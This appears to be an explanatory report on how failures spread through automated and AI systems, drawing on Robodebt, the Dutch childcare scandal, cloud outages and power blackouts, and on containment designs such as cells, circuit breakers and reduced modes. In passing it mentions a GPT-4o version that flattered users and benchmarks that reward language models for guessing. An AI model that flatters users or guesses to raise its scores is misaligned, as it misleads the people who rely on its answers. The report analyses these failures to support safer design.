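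Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The person correctly reported no income while on benefits. But the person's annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme counted A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method worked only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular ones.

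Robodebt was automated but did not use machine learning. The computers correctly applied a wrong rule, so better software would not have helped. This was a common-cause failure, like the faulty pump update in the thirty towns. Staff had made about 20,000 checks a year by hand, and they often asked employers for records. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 checks a week and left people to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

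When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings or change the scheme, which went on to produce thousands more debts. Rulings at that level applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal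 Court.

The debts also harmed other parts of people's lives. The government passed debts to private collectors and took money from tax refunds, which left people little time to dispute a claim before it affected their rent or other bills. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Other witnesses said they had become afraid to deal with the welfare agency, which can keep people from claiming help they are entitled to.

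### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on earlier applications, to give each new application a risk score. Officials then reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

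Even an accurate model can flag mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 families cheat, and a model flags 90% of those families and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 900 cheating families and 9,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged families have done anything wrong. The harm to the honest families depends on what happens after they are flagged.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was partly a failure of machine learning and partly one of law and administration. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €10,000 for childcare and couldn't prove a €200 contribution of their own might have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials often refused payment plans to parents they labelled deliberately negligent. The rule was older than the risk model, and some parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. In an investigation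 that began in 2013, for example, officials suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped payments to about 300 of its families.

Parents who went to court faced another kind of shared cause of failure, because every judge had to follow the same interpretation of the law. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so appeals did not offer the protection that normally comes from a judge looking at the case afresh. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

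The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and later recognised many more. It promised each parent at least €30,000. Many parents had taken on other debts to pay the tax authority, and some lost their homes or jobs. In 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

The effect on family life is less clear. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. In 2022 it compared affected families with similar ones and found no indication that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The count of 1,115 reflects how vulnerable many of these families were and is not an estimate of how many children were removed because of the scandal.

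### When people copy earlier choices

An error can spread without any authority imposing it. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way, and each person may be acting reasonably.

Suppose hospitals choose one after another between two AI programs for reading scans, and program A is better. Each hospital runs a small trial that has a two-thirds chance of favouring A. Hospitals can see what earlier ones bought but not their trial results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a hospital follows its own trial.

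The first hospital follows its own trial. The second does too, because even if its trial disagrees with the first hospital's choice, the evidence is balanced. If both choose B, the third hospital knows that two trials favoured B. Even if its own trial favours A, the evidence is two to one for B, so it buys B. The fourth hospital learns nothing from that purchase, since the third would have bought B whatever its own trial showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also buys B, as do all the hospitals after it.

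The first two trials both favour A with probability 4/9 and both favour B with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two hospitals start afresh. The chance that the hospitals end up copying the wrong choice is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

If 101 hospitals had instead published their trial results and all chosen the program that most of the trials favoured, they would have chosen the wrong one about 0.03% of the time. A long list of customers can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks, even if every customer ran a proper trial.

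In practice, people often escape such cascades. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, thousands of people in separate online groups chose among unfamiliar songs. When participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, early leads grew and different songs became popular in different groups. But over time, popularity moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal in 15 of the 16 groups with visible download counts.

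Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their results differed from those of isolated agents about nine times as much as in the human experiment. When the songs were also listed by popularity, with the most popular first, the difference was about four times as large as for people. With this ordered list, the AI groups showed almost no self-correction on average.

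The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked. The agents' task also differed from Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, where each model received a clear signal with a stated accuracy. An agent choosing among 48 titles has little evidence of its own and cannot recommend a song it never selects. Recommendation systems that show people only a few options have the same limitation.

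More capable models herded less in the song experiment, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list. This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that capable models trade more alike, because a model can resist the crowd and still make the same decision as other models if they all reason in the same way.

### Accepting wrong advice

Organisations often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. In many cases the person accepts them, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

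| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary days could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group gave the right answer less than half the time.

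Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent users from following its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of such training, six written cases and advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. However, written cases leave out the examinations and colleagues that might expose a mistake in a hospital.

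*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on how such problems can make one another worse. Detailed explanations of an AI system's output can increase automation bias, because a busy doctor may not have time to assess them and may take their presence as a sign of quality. Extra warnings can have a similar result if there are so many that staff start to ignore them. An operator who responds to one error by adding explanations and alarms could therefore end up with staff who check less carefully. People can also trust a system too little, rejecting a generally accurate one after seeing it fail once.

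## Stopping a failure from spreading

Since people often accept wrong advice, operators can't rely on staff to catch every error before it spreads. Designers therefore build containment into the system itself. They can lower the propagation rate λ, so that each failure causes fewer others, or cap the number of parts that a failure can reach. In the branching model, the two approaches have these effects on a cascade that starts with one failure:

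| Design | Mean cascade size | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9, no boundary | 10 | 1.7% |
| λ = 0.7, no boundary | 3.3 | 0.003% |
| λ = 0.9, boundary that stops the cascade at 10 failures | 3.8 | None, if the boundary holds |

Cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the mean cascade size by two-thirds and makes a very large cascade about 600 times less likely. The boundary reduces the mean almost as much without changing λ. It also protects against a wrong estimate of λ, because if λ were really 1.2, a cascade with no boundary could grow without limit. Neither approach helps much when a shared cause starts many failures at once.

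The general way to lower λ is loose coupling. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend it for AI because it makes rapid cascades less likely and gives people time to adjust. It usually requires extra stock, spare capacity or slower operation.

### Cells

In software, a cell is a complete copy of a service that handles a fixed share of users and shares no data with other cells. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. With ten equal cells, a failure in one affects 10% of users. Cells don't have to detect a fault to contain it, so they can contain faults that nobody foresaw.

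The operator has to run many copies of the service, and AWS's *Cell deployment* warns that there may be tens, hundreds or thousands. Cells also need more spare capacity in total than a single pool. Suppose a service receives an average of 1,000 independent requests a second. To cover a surge of three standard deviations, a single pool needs capacity for about 1,095 requests a second. Ten cells that average 100 each need capacity for 130 each, or 1,300 in total.

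Cells stop containing failures when something connects them, as happened in London on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a cable fault cut power to a data centre hosting one of the region's three zones. The backup generators didn't start, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Work then moved to the other two zones and used up their capacity, while some regional control software still depended on components in the failed zone. Customers in the healthy zones saw errors and delays too.

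If the three zones had been carrying equal loads, each remaining zone would have needed enough spare capacity to handle 50% more than its existing load. With ten zones, each would have needed only 11% more. Google's engineers stopped sending requests to the failed zone and gave priority to customers with reserved capacity. They later readmitted traffic gradually, and the disruption lasted about six hours.

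### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker monitors one service's calls to another and stops them when too many fail. An example in Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* shows why giving up quickly can help. A service receives 1,000 requests a second and has 1,000 threads, each of which handles one request at a time. Normally about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests start waiting for data that never arrives, and the service gives up on each one only after 100 seconds. Those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 threads, so the service runs out and about 80% of all requests fail. If it returned an error at once for the affected requests, only the original 5% would fail.

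A circuit breaker has three states. With example settings, it works like this:

1. **Closed:** Make every call and record the last 20 results. If 10 or more are failures, switch to open.
2. **Open:** Return an error immediately, without making the call. After 30 seconds, switch to half-open.
3. **Half-open:** Make one test call at a time and return an error for all others. After five successes in a row, clear the record and switch to closed. After any failure, switch back to open and restart the 30 seconds.

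Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the half-open state prevents a flood of requests from overwhelming a service that is still recovering.

An open breaker also refuses some calls that would have succeeded, which becomes a serious problem if the breaker covers too much. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) describes a database that splits its customers by name. If the part for A to H is overloaded, a breaker for the whole database also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose data is in other parts. Such a breaker could also defeat the purpose of cells by cutting off all of them when one fails.

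*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes an outage at the audiobook company Audible. Information about a popular book was missing, and the app and its users kept retrying until the service ran out of capacity. A circuit breaker for that one book could have prevented the outage, but a breaker for all audiobook requests would have caused one.

### Retry limits and random delays

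AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that five layers of software that each try three times can send a database 243 times its normal load. AWS usually retries at only one layer and limits retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and successful calls put tokens back.

A token bucket would have let the overloaded database in the earlier example recover without an operator's help. That database could answer 300 queries a second but was receiving 600. Suppose the application earns one retry token for every ten successful queries. While every answer is late, it earns no tokens, so it soon runs out and sends only the 200 new queries each second. The database can then clear its backlog at 100 queries a second.

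Clients should also wait longer after each failure and add a random delay. If 1,000 clients lose their connection together and all retry one second later, the service receives 1,000 requests at once. If they spread their retries over ten seconds, it receives about 100 a second. The drawbacks are that users wait longer and some requests fail that would have succeeded with another attempt. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota and random delays as defaults in the company's programming tools.

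Each client tracks only its own calls, which limits how well circuit breakers and token buckets control retries. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulated the same traffic divided among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. With many clients, circuit breakers stopped retries too early, while token buckets, which started full, emptied too slowly and allowed almost unlimited retries. Large numbers of short-lived AI agents could have the same problem unless they shared one retry limit. The simulation did not model overload, so it can't show which device is better at preventing a collapse.

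### Load shedding

A service can't rely on every caller to limit its retries, so it may need to protect itself through load shedding. The server monitors a measure such as queue length and refuses new requests when that measure exceeds a set limit. Some users get errors so that the server can keep answering others, and the operator can choose to refuse the least important requests first.

Load shedding, which means refusing some requests to prevent overload, has to start early. Google describes a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but begins to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, the load must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. Load shedding works badly if refusing a request takes nearly as much computing as answering it, or if refused callers immediately try again.

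Power grids shed load by automatically disconnecting customers, usually when a falling frequency shows that demand exceeds generation. Grids in Spain and Portugal did this on 28 April 2025, but both countries still lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this to a cascade in which high voltage made generators disconnect and their loss raised the voltage further. Shedding load can correct a shortage of generation, but it doesn't lower the voltage. Load shedding may have raised the voltage that day, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

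### Islanding

Islanding separates part of a power grid from the rest. In the Iberian blackout, three groups of generators producing about 2,000 MW in total disconnected within 20 seconds. The frequency fell to 48 hertz, according to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, and Iberian generators fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco then disconnected 24 seconds after the first group of generators had.

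The separation kept the failure almost entirely within the peninsula. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of the European grid. But Spain and Portugal could not keep running alone. A separated grid needs enough generation to meet its own demand and the means to control its voltage and frequency, which are expensive to maintain for rare emergencies. It also loses help from neighbouring grids, so separating too early or in the wrong place can cause a blackout that the wider grid might have prevented. None of the causes ENTSO-E identifies for the Iberian blackout involves AI.

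### Staged rollout and automatic reversal

Dividing a system into cells offers little protection if the operator sends the same faulty update to all of them at once. In a staged rollout, the operator first releases an update to a small share of machines and compares their error rate with that of the others. The update goes to more machines if the error rate stays normal, and software automatically restores the previous version if the rate rises too far. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its 2024 failure.

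The main drawback of a staged rollout is delay, which gives attackers more time to exploit any flaw the update was meant to fix. A staged rollout can also miss rare faults. If one request in a million triggers a fault, a first stage that handles 100,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the trigger doesn't occur during the rollout, no amount of traffic will reveal the fault.

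### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's cloud business had used a staged rollout before its worldwide outage in June 2025. Google's incident report, which a customer reposted as Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives this sequence in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Google adds new quota checks to Service Control, the program that decides whether to accept each request to its cloud services, and releases the code region by region |
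| 12 June, about 10:45 a.m. | A policy record with blank fields enters the database and reaches every region within seconds, and Service Control starts crashing repeatedly |
| Within 10 minutes | Engineers find the cause |
| After about 25 minutes | They have an emergency switch ready to turn off the faulty code |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region, and smaller regions begin to recover |
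| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers in Google's large Iowa region |

The new code did nothing until a policy change triggered it, so the faulty version passed through a staged rollout to every region without causing an error. The bad policy record skipped those stages because Google copied such data worldwide almost instantly. It spread because Google did not copy the data gradually, with time to check it in one region before sending it to the next.

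The code itself lacked two other protections. It had no error handling for blank fields, so Service Control crashed instead of rejecting the record. It also had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few users at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know this, since the fault stayed hidden for two weeks after the release. A flag would have helped only if somebody had also tested the code with a policy that triggered the fault.

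The same record caused every region to fail, so this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade between regions. In the larger regions, overload then slowed the recovery. Many copies of Service Control restarted together, without random delays to spread out their requests, and the database they all read from couldn't keep up. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases.

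The outage also took down the page where Google reports problems, so the company's first public notice came about an hour late. *Beyond Downtime*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Discord, Snapchat, Spotify and OpenAI had trouble. The cause Google gave does not involve AI.

Google planned to copy such data gradually and to make Service Control "fail open", which means accepting requests when a check breaks. This might let some customers exceed their limits for a while if a quota check breaks, or let in an unauthorized person if a permission check does. Gradual copying is also risky because regions will sometimes hold different versions of the data. Hochstein wonders whether that inconsistency will cause a future outage.

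### Containing AI agents and models

Google has written similar protections into its rules for AI agents that help run its services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that have their own identities and receive only the permissions they need for a task. Rate limits and circuit breakers stop runaway loops. Tools must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. To take a group of servers out of service, an agent must go through separate control software, which first checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity.

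These are design rules, not experimental results. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe nightly tests on recent incidents, but those tests measure whether an agent chooses the right fix and don't check whether the rules would stop a wrong one.

A spending limit can cap how many agents take part in a failure. If each agent starts an average of 1.2 others, the number of agents could grow without limit, as in a cascade with λ = 1.2. But if each agent costs $5 to run and they all share a budget of $100, no more than 20 can ever run. The money may run out halfway through a job, though, perhaps after an agent has closed one water main and before it has opened another. A limit on how often programs can make requests would have helped in Anthropic's test, where agents' programs asked for a job slot 30 times a second. At one request a second, they would have made about 80,000 requests instead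 of 2.4 million.

Human checks are most useful before irreversible actions. If a utility's AI agents take 1,000 actions a day and 20 are irreversible, one person might examine those 20 properly but could only glance at all 1,000. But if the reviewer has no information from outside the AI system, automation bias may turn the check into a formality.

For physical equipment, designers can add a delay between a model's output and the action it triggers. The invented town's controller could alert an operator and wait 30 minutes before any large cut in pumping. With a tank that holds several hours of water, waiting would do little harm if the cut turned out to be right. But the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the decision. It would also be useless in an emergency like the Iberian blackout, which left operators only 24 seconds before the grid split. Fast processes need automatic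 limits that engineers set in advance.

Developers can release updates to AI models in stages too, but counting crashes is not enough to catch a bad update. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users kept running normally. If a new model gives dangerous advice only once in 100,000 answers, human reviewers are unlikely to read enough answers to see a case. Another AI model could read that many, although it might miss the same errors.

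Reversing a change has worked in at least one AI outage. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models depended on, and business customers began to get errors. According to Google Cloud's incident log, engineers, rather than software, started a rollback to the previous configuration. They also added capacity, and service returned to normal after about two hours.

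The evidence for using these devices with AI is therefore uneven:

| Device | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Blocking or returning unconfirmed messages between agents | Experiments with planted errors |
| Blocking an action until the agent has read its messages | Experiment that reran failed group orders |
| Reversing a faulty configuration change | A real outage |
| Narrow permissions, rate limits and dry runs | Google's rules for its own agents |
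| Shared spending limits, and delays before physical actions | Reasoning from loose coupling and older systems |

### When the safeguard is the problem

The filter that failed in February was a safeguard, and so were the two generator controllers in London. The controllers ran identical logic, and both detected live voltage on a power feed that engineers had disconnected for repairs, so neither started the generators. Microsoft's automatic rerouting, another safeguard, spread the overload it was meant to relieve.

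Hochstein conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. This fits Perrow's argument that every spare adds possible interactions, and it is a serious objection to adding more devices.

Even if the conjecture is right, safeguards may still do more good than harm. Suppose 100 faults a year would become major incidents without safeguards. If safeguards stop 95 of them but cause three other major incidents, the operator has eight a year instead of 100, even though safeguards caused more than a third of the eight. To tell whether a safeguard is worth keeping, operators would need to count the failures it stopped as well as the ones it caused, but stopped failures rarely lead to a public report.

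One reply to the objection is to use simpler safeguards. AWS prefers token buckets to circuit breakers partly because a breaker switches a system between two modes, which makes testing hard and can slow recovery. Google advises engineers to keep load shedding simple and to be able to turn it off quickly. The emergency switch in June 2025 was a safeguard of this kind, and it worked. Google also warns that keeping such settings in one central system speeds up changes but can make many servers fail together, as the policy record did.

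The other response is to test safeguards under load, since code that never runs often doesn't work. Google recommends routinely running a few servers close to overload. Its search engineers push groups of servers beyond their rated capacity, according to *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Tests should also increase the load until the service fails, then return it to normal to check whether the service recovers without help.

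Testing has limits, because a system can behave differently during repairs or recovery. In London, a routine generator test six days before the outage found problems. The repairs left the site on a single power feed, and when that feed failed, the hidden fault in the controllers was exposed. Google has since repeated the test with the site's full load, and staff now practise the emergency procedure twice a shift, including starting the generators by hand.

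## Backups, reduced modes and adaptation to surprise

Containment limits how far a failure spreads, but people in the affected area still need the service. Spare equipment can sometimes keep it running in full. If not, the operator can offer a reduced version. When no plan fits the situation, staff have to improvise.

### The N−1 rule

Power grid operators plan their spare capacity with the N−1 rule. A grid with N elements (lines, transformers and generators) must be able to lose any one of them without overloading the others or starting a cascade.

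Suppose two lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 MW. Under the rule they may carry only 100 MW between them, because either must be able to take the whole load if the other fails. Half the capacity is idle on an ordinary day. The idle share falls as the number of lines rises, and a stricter N−2 rule, which covers the loss of any two lines, costs more:

| Equal lines | Usable capacity under N−1 | Usable capacity under N−2 |
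|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The rule also affects where the power comes from. If the town needs 130 MW, the two lines could bring in all of it, but N−1 limits them to 100 MW, so a local power station has to supply the other 30 MW. If local power costs $80 per megawatt-hour and distant power $30, the rule costs the town $1,500 an hour, or about $13 million a year at constant demand.

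After each loss, operators must adjust the grid so that it can survive another. North American operators typically have 30 minutes to do this, and a second failure in that time can start a cascade. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines near Cleveland, Ohio, sagged into overgrown trees and failed within 36 minutes of one another, although each was carrying less than its rated load. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working earlier that afternoon, so its operators didn't realise they needed to act. The cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

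Near-simultaneous losses are much more common than chance would suggest. The utility whose records Dobson and Carreras studied had about 2.4 line outages a day. If these had been independent and equally likely at any time, only about 15 in the whole ten years would have come within a minute of the one before. More than 1,000 did, even counting only those at the very start of a cascade. Storms and faults that disconnect several lines together are likely reasons.

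Because there are too many combinations of failures to check them all, planners choose those with an obvious shared cause, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers. The simulated Polish grid, for example, has 2,886 possible single line losses but about 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion groups of three.

An AI company that applies the N−1 rule has to decide what counts as one element. Nine busy servers and a spare satisfy the rule for servers, but if all ten share a power feed or run the same faulty model, a fault that disables the nine also disables the spare.

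### When the backup caused the outage

Workday, which sells software for payroll, timekeeping and other staff records, keeps a disaster recovery site, a second set of systems that can take over if a main data centre fails. According to an alert in the Nevada System of Higher Education's *Resolved* (2026), Workday's engineers were trying to repair a service interruption at a data centre called WD1 on 24 August 2026 and were preparing the recovery site in case they couldn't. After an earlier outage, when a data centre in Portland, Oregon, lost power in November 2023, Workday (2023) said that backup power failures had complicated the recovery.

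On 13 November 2026, Workday's recovery site started an outage. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes Workday's notice to customers from a copy that Washington University in St. Louis passed on. According to the notice, services at the recovery site "unexpectedly connected to Production databases", meaning the live ones, during a check of weekly maintenance. This left data "in an inconsistent state", and Workday took all of WD1's live customer systems offline.

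Employees could not clock in or out, see their pay or finish enrolling for benefits. The system went down at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, and a Workday spokesperson said service was back by 11 a.m. on Saturday, almost 18 hours later. Frank (2026), in *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*, reports that Workday itself restricted access in response to the problem. That was probably sensible, since employees who kept entering data could have made the inconsistencies harder to repair.

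Workday has not said how many customers lost service. Kerravala put the number at more than 10,000 companies, but only about 11,500 organisations use Workday. The outage affected one data centre according to the notice, or two according to the spokesperson, so Kerravala's figure would be right only if those sites served nearly all of Workday's customers.

A backup database needs recent data to be useful, so unlike a spare pump, it can't stay disconnected until someone needs it. It must have some link to the live database, and a fault can cross that link. A third recovery site would have added another link. A safer design would copy data in one direction only and would not let the recovery site change live records until a person declares a disaster. The drawback is that this adds a step that could go wrong in a real disaster. None of these accounts connects AI with the failure.

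Kerravala advises companies to plan for the loss of an entire service, not just a server or data centre. For an employer that uses Workday, the plan could be as simple as paper timesheets.

### A ladder of reduced modes

Paper timesheets are a form of graceful degradation. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, include this in their definition of resilience, which allows a system to run in a degraded state as long as it keeps its essential functions. For an AI-controlled service, the designer has to decide in advance what the reduced states are and what should trigger each one. The invented town's water utility might use this ladder:

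| Mode | How the pumps run | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The AI controller sets all pump speeds | None (normal operation) |
| Narrower operation | The controller can change pumping by at most 10% an hour | Demand differs from the forecast by more than 15% for an hour |
| Fixed rules | The pumps follow a timetable based on past demand | The tank sensor and flow meters disagree by more than 10% of the tank's volume, or the controller stops responding for a minute |
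| Manual control | Staff read a gauge on the tank and set the pumps by hand | Water pressure at the hospital falls below a set limit |
| Safe stop | A separate switch turns off the affected pumps | A pump overheats, or a test finds contaminated water |

The utility can skip steps. Contaminated water, for example, should stop the pumps whatever mode they are in.

Suppose the sensor sticks at "full" when the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres. The town draws 400 cubic metres an hour, and the controller pumps in only 150. The tank loses 250 an hour and would be empty in eight hours. But the flow meters show that water is leaving faster than it arrives, while the sensor shows no change. After 48 minutes, the gap between the metered loss and the sensor reading reaches 200 cubic metres, or 10% of the tank, and the timetable takes over with the tank still 90% full.

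The timetable works here because it doesn't use the level sensor. A rule such as "pump when the tank is half empty" would have relied on the same false reading as the AI controller. Each lower mode should therefore need fewer working parts than the one above it.

A separate, simple program should watch for the triggers. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that an AI system in truly new conditions may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically, so the utility can't rely on it to switch itself to a reduced mode. The utility also needs a rule for restoring full autonomy. If it did so as soon as the readings agreed, a sensor with a loose wire could switch the pumps between modes repeatedly. It would be safer to wait until the readings had agreed for a day and an engineer had found the fault.

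Sharma and Pursiainen describe four kinds of human oversight for different tasks. Full automation suits work that is too fast for people, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person supervises and can override the system. A person must approve each high-consequence step, such as restoring service after a failure. In an unexpected crisis, people set the goals and limits. The proposal is based on earlier research, not on a trial. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that it gives people the largest role when stress and information overload are most likely to impair their judgement.

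### Models that decline to answer

An AI model can also step down for a single decision. Abstention means that the model declines to decide and passes the case to a person or a simpler rule. If a wrong decision costs C and passing the case on costs A, a model that is right with probability p should decide only when its expected loss, (1 − p)C, is less than A. That gives

p > 1 − A/C

If a wrong pumping decision costs $10,000 and an operator's check costs $50, the controller should act alone only when it is more than 99.5% likely to be right.

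This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and in unfamiliar conditions it often isn't. A simple model might tell leaks from normal operation by how far the pressure has dropped, and calculate the probability of a leak as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the distance past a dividing line. At z = 2 the probability is 88%, and at z = 10 it is 99.995%. The training data may include no drop that large, and the real cause could be an earthquake or a broken gauge, but the model's confidence rises because the reading is further from the line. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of a common type of neural network also approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

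A second model could check whether each input looks familiar, but this is hard to do well. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested models that estimate how likely an input is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the animal and vehicle photographs.

Some unfamiliar situations also consist entirely of familiar readings. "Tank full" and an outflow of 400 cubic metres an hour are each ordinary, but the combination is impossible over time. The utility catches it because an engineer knew to compare the two. Eigner and colleagues note that models also get worse as the world drifts away from their training data. This drift can be too slow for any single day to look unusual.

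Language models have an additional problem because developers often test them in ways that discourage abstention. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. Changing the scoring would remove the incentive to guess when unsure, but it would not give the model a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar conditions.

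### When stopping is a hazard

Driverless taxi companies can also reduce service in steps, by running fewer cars, keeping them off certain roads or stopping the service. Waymo ran a reduced fleet and paused its service at times during storms in November 2026. This approach suits storms because forecasts usually give hours of warning, so cars can finish their trips and return to a depot before the streets flood. The San Francisco blackout came without such warning. Pausing the service also means that people who were counting on a taxi have to find another way home in bad weather.

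A stop can also be dangerous for the people closest to the machine. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, its standard way of reaching a safe state, and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been much safer, but the software would have had to detect that she was underneath the car.

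Whether a system can stop safely depends on how long its users can go without the service. A water utility can stop its pumps for an hour if the tank is full. A hospital ventilator has no such reserve, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. For systems like these, the last fallback has to be a simple mode that keeps running.

### Can people take over?

Manual control is one of the last fallbacks in many systems, so planners have to check that enough people will be available. Suppose a regional company runs the pumps in thirty towns, and each town needs somebody to operate them by hand on 1% of nights. If those nights are independent, three trained operators will be too few only about once in 12 years. But a faulty update that stops every controller at once would leave 27 towns without an operator. The company could train local plumbers or firefighters to follow a one-page procedure, which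 would be much cheaper than keeping thirty operators on call.

Those people also need time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel about 800 metres before the slowest driver took over. Designing for the average driver would leave many others too little time.

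A person who takes over from an automated system must also work out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute. But the pilots had pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

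The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operators then get little practice because the machine does the daily work. AI could make this worse by taking over judgement as well as routine tasks.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI may erode a skill comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It compared examinations without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the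 three months after:

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

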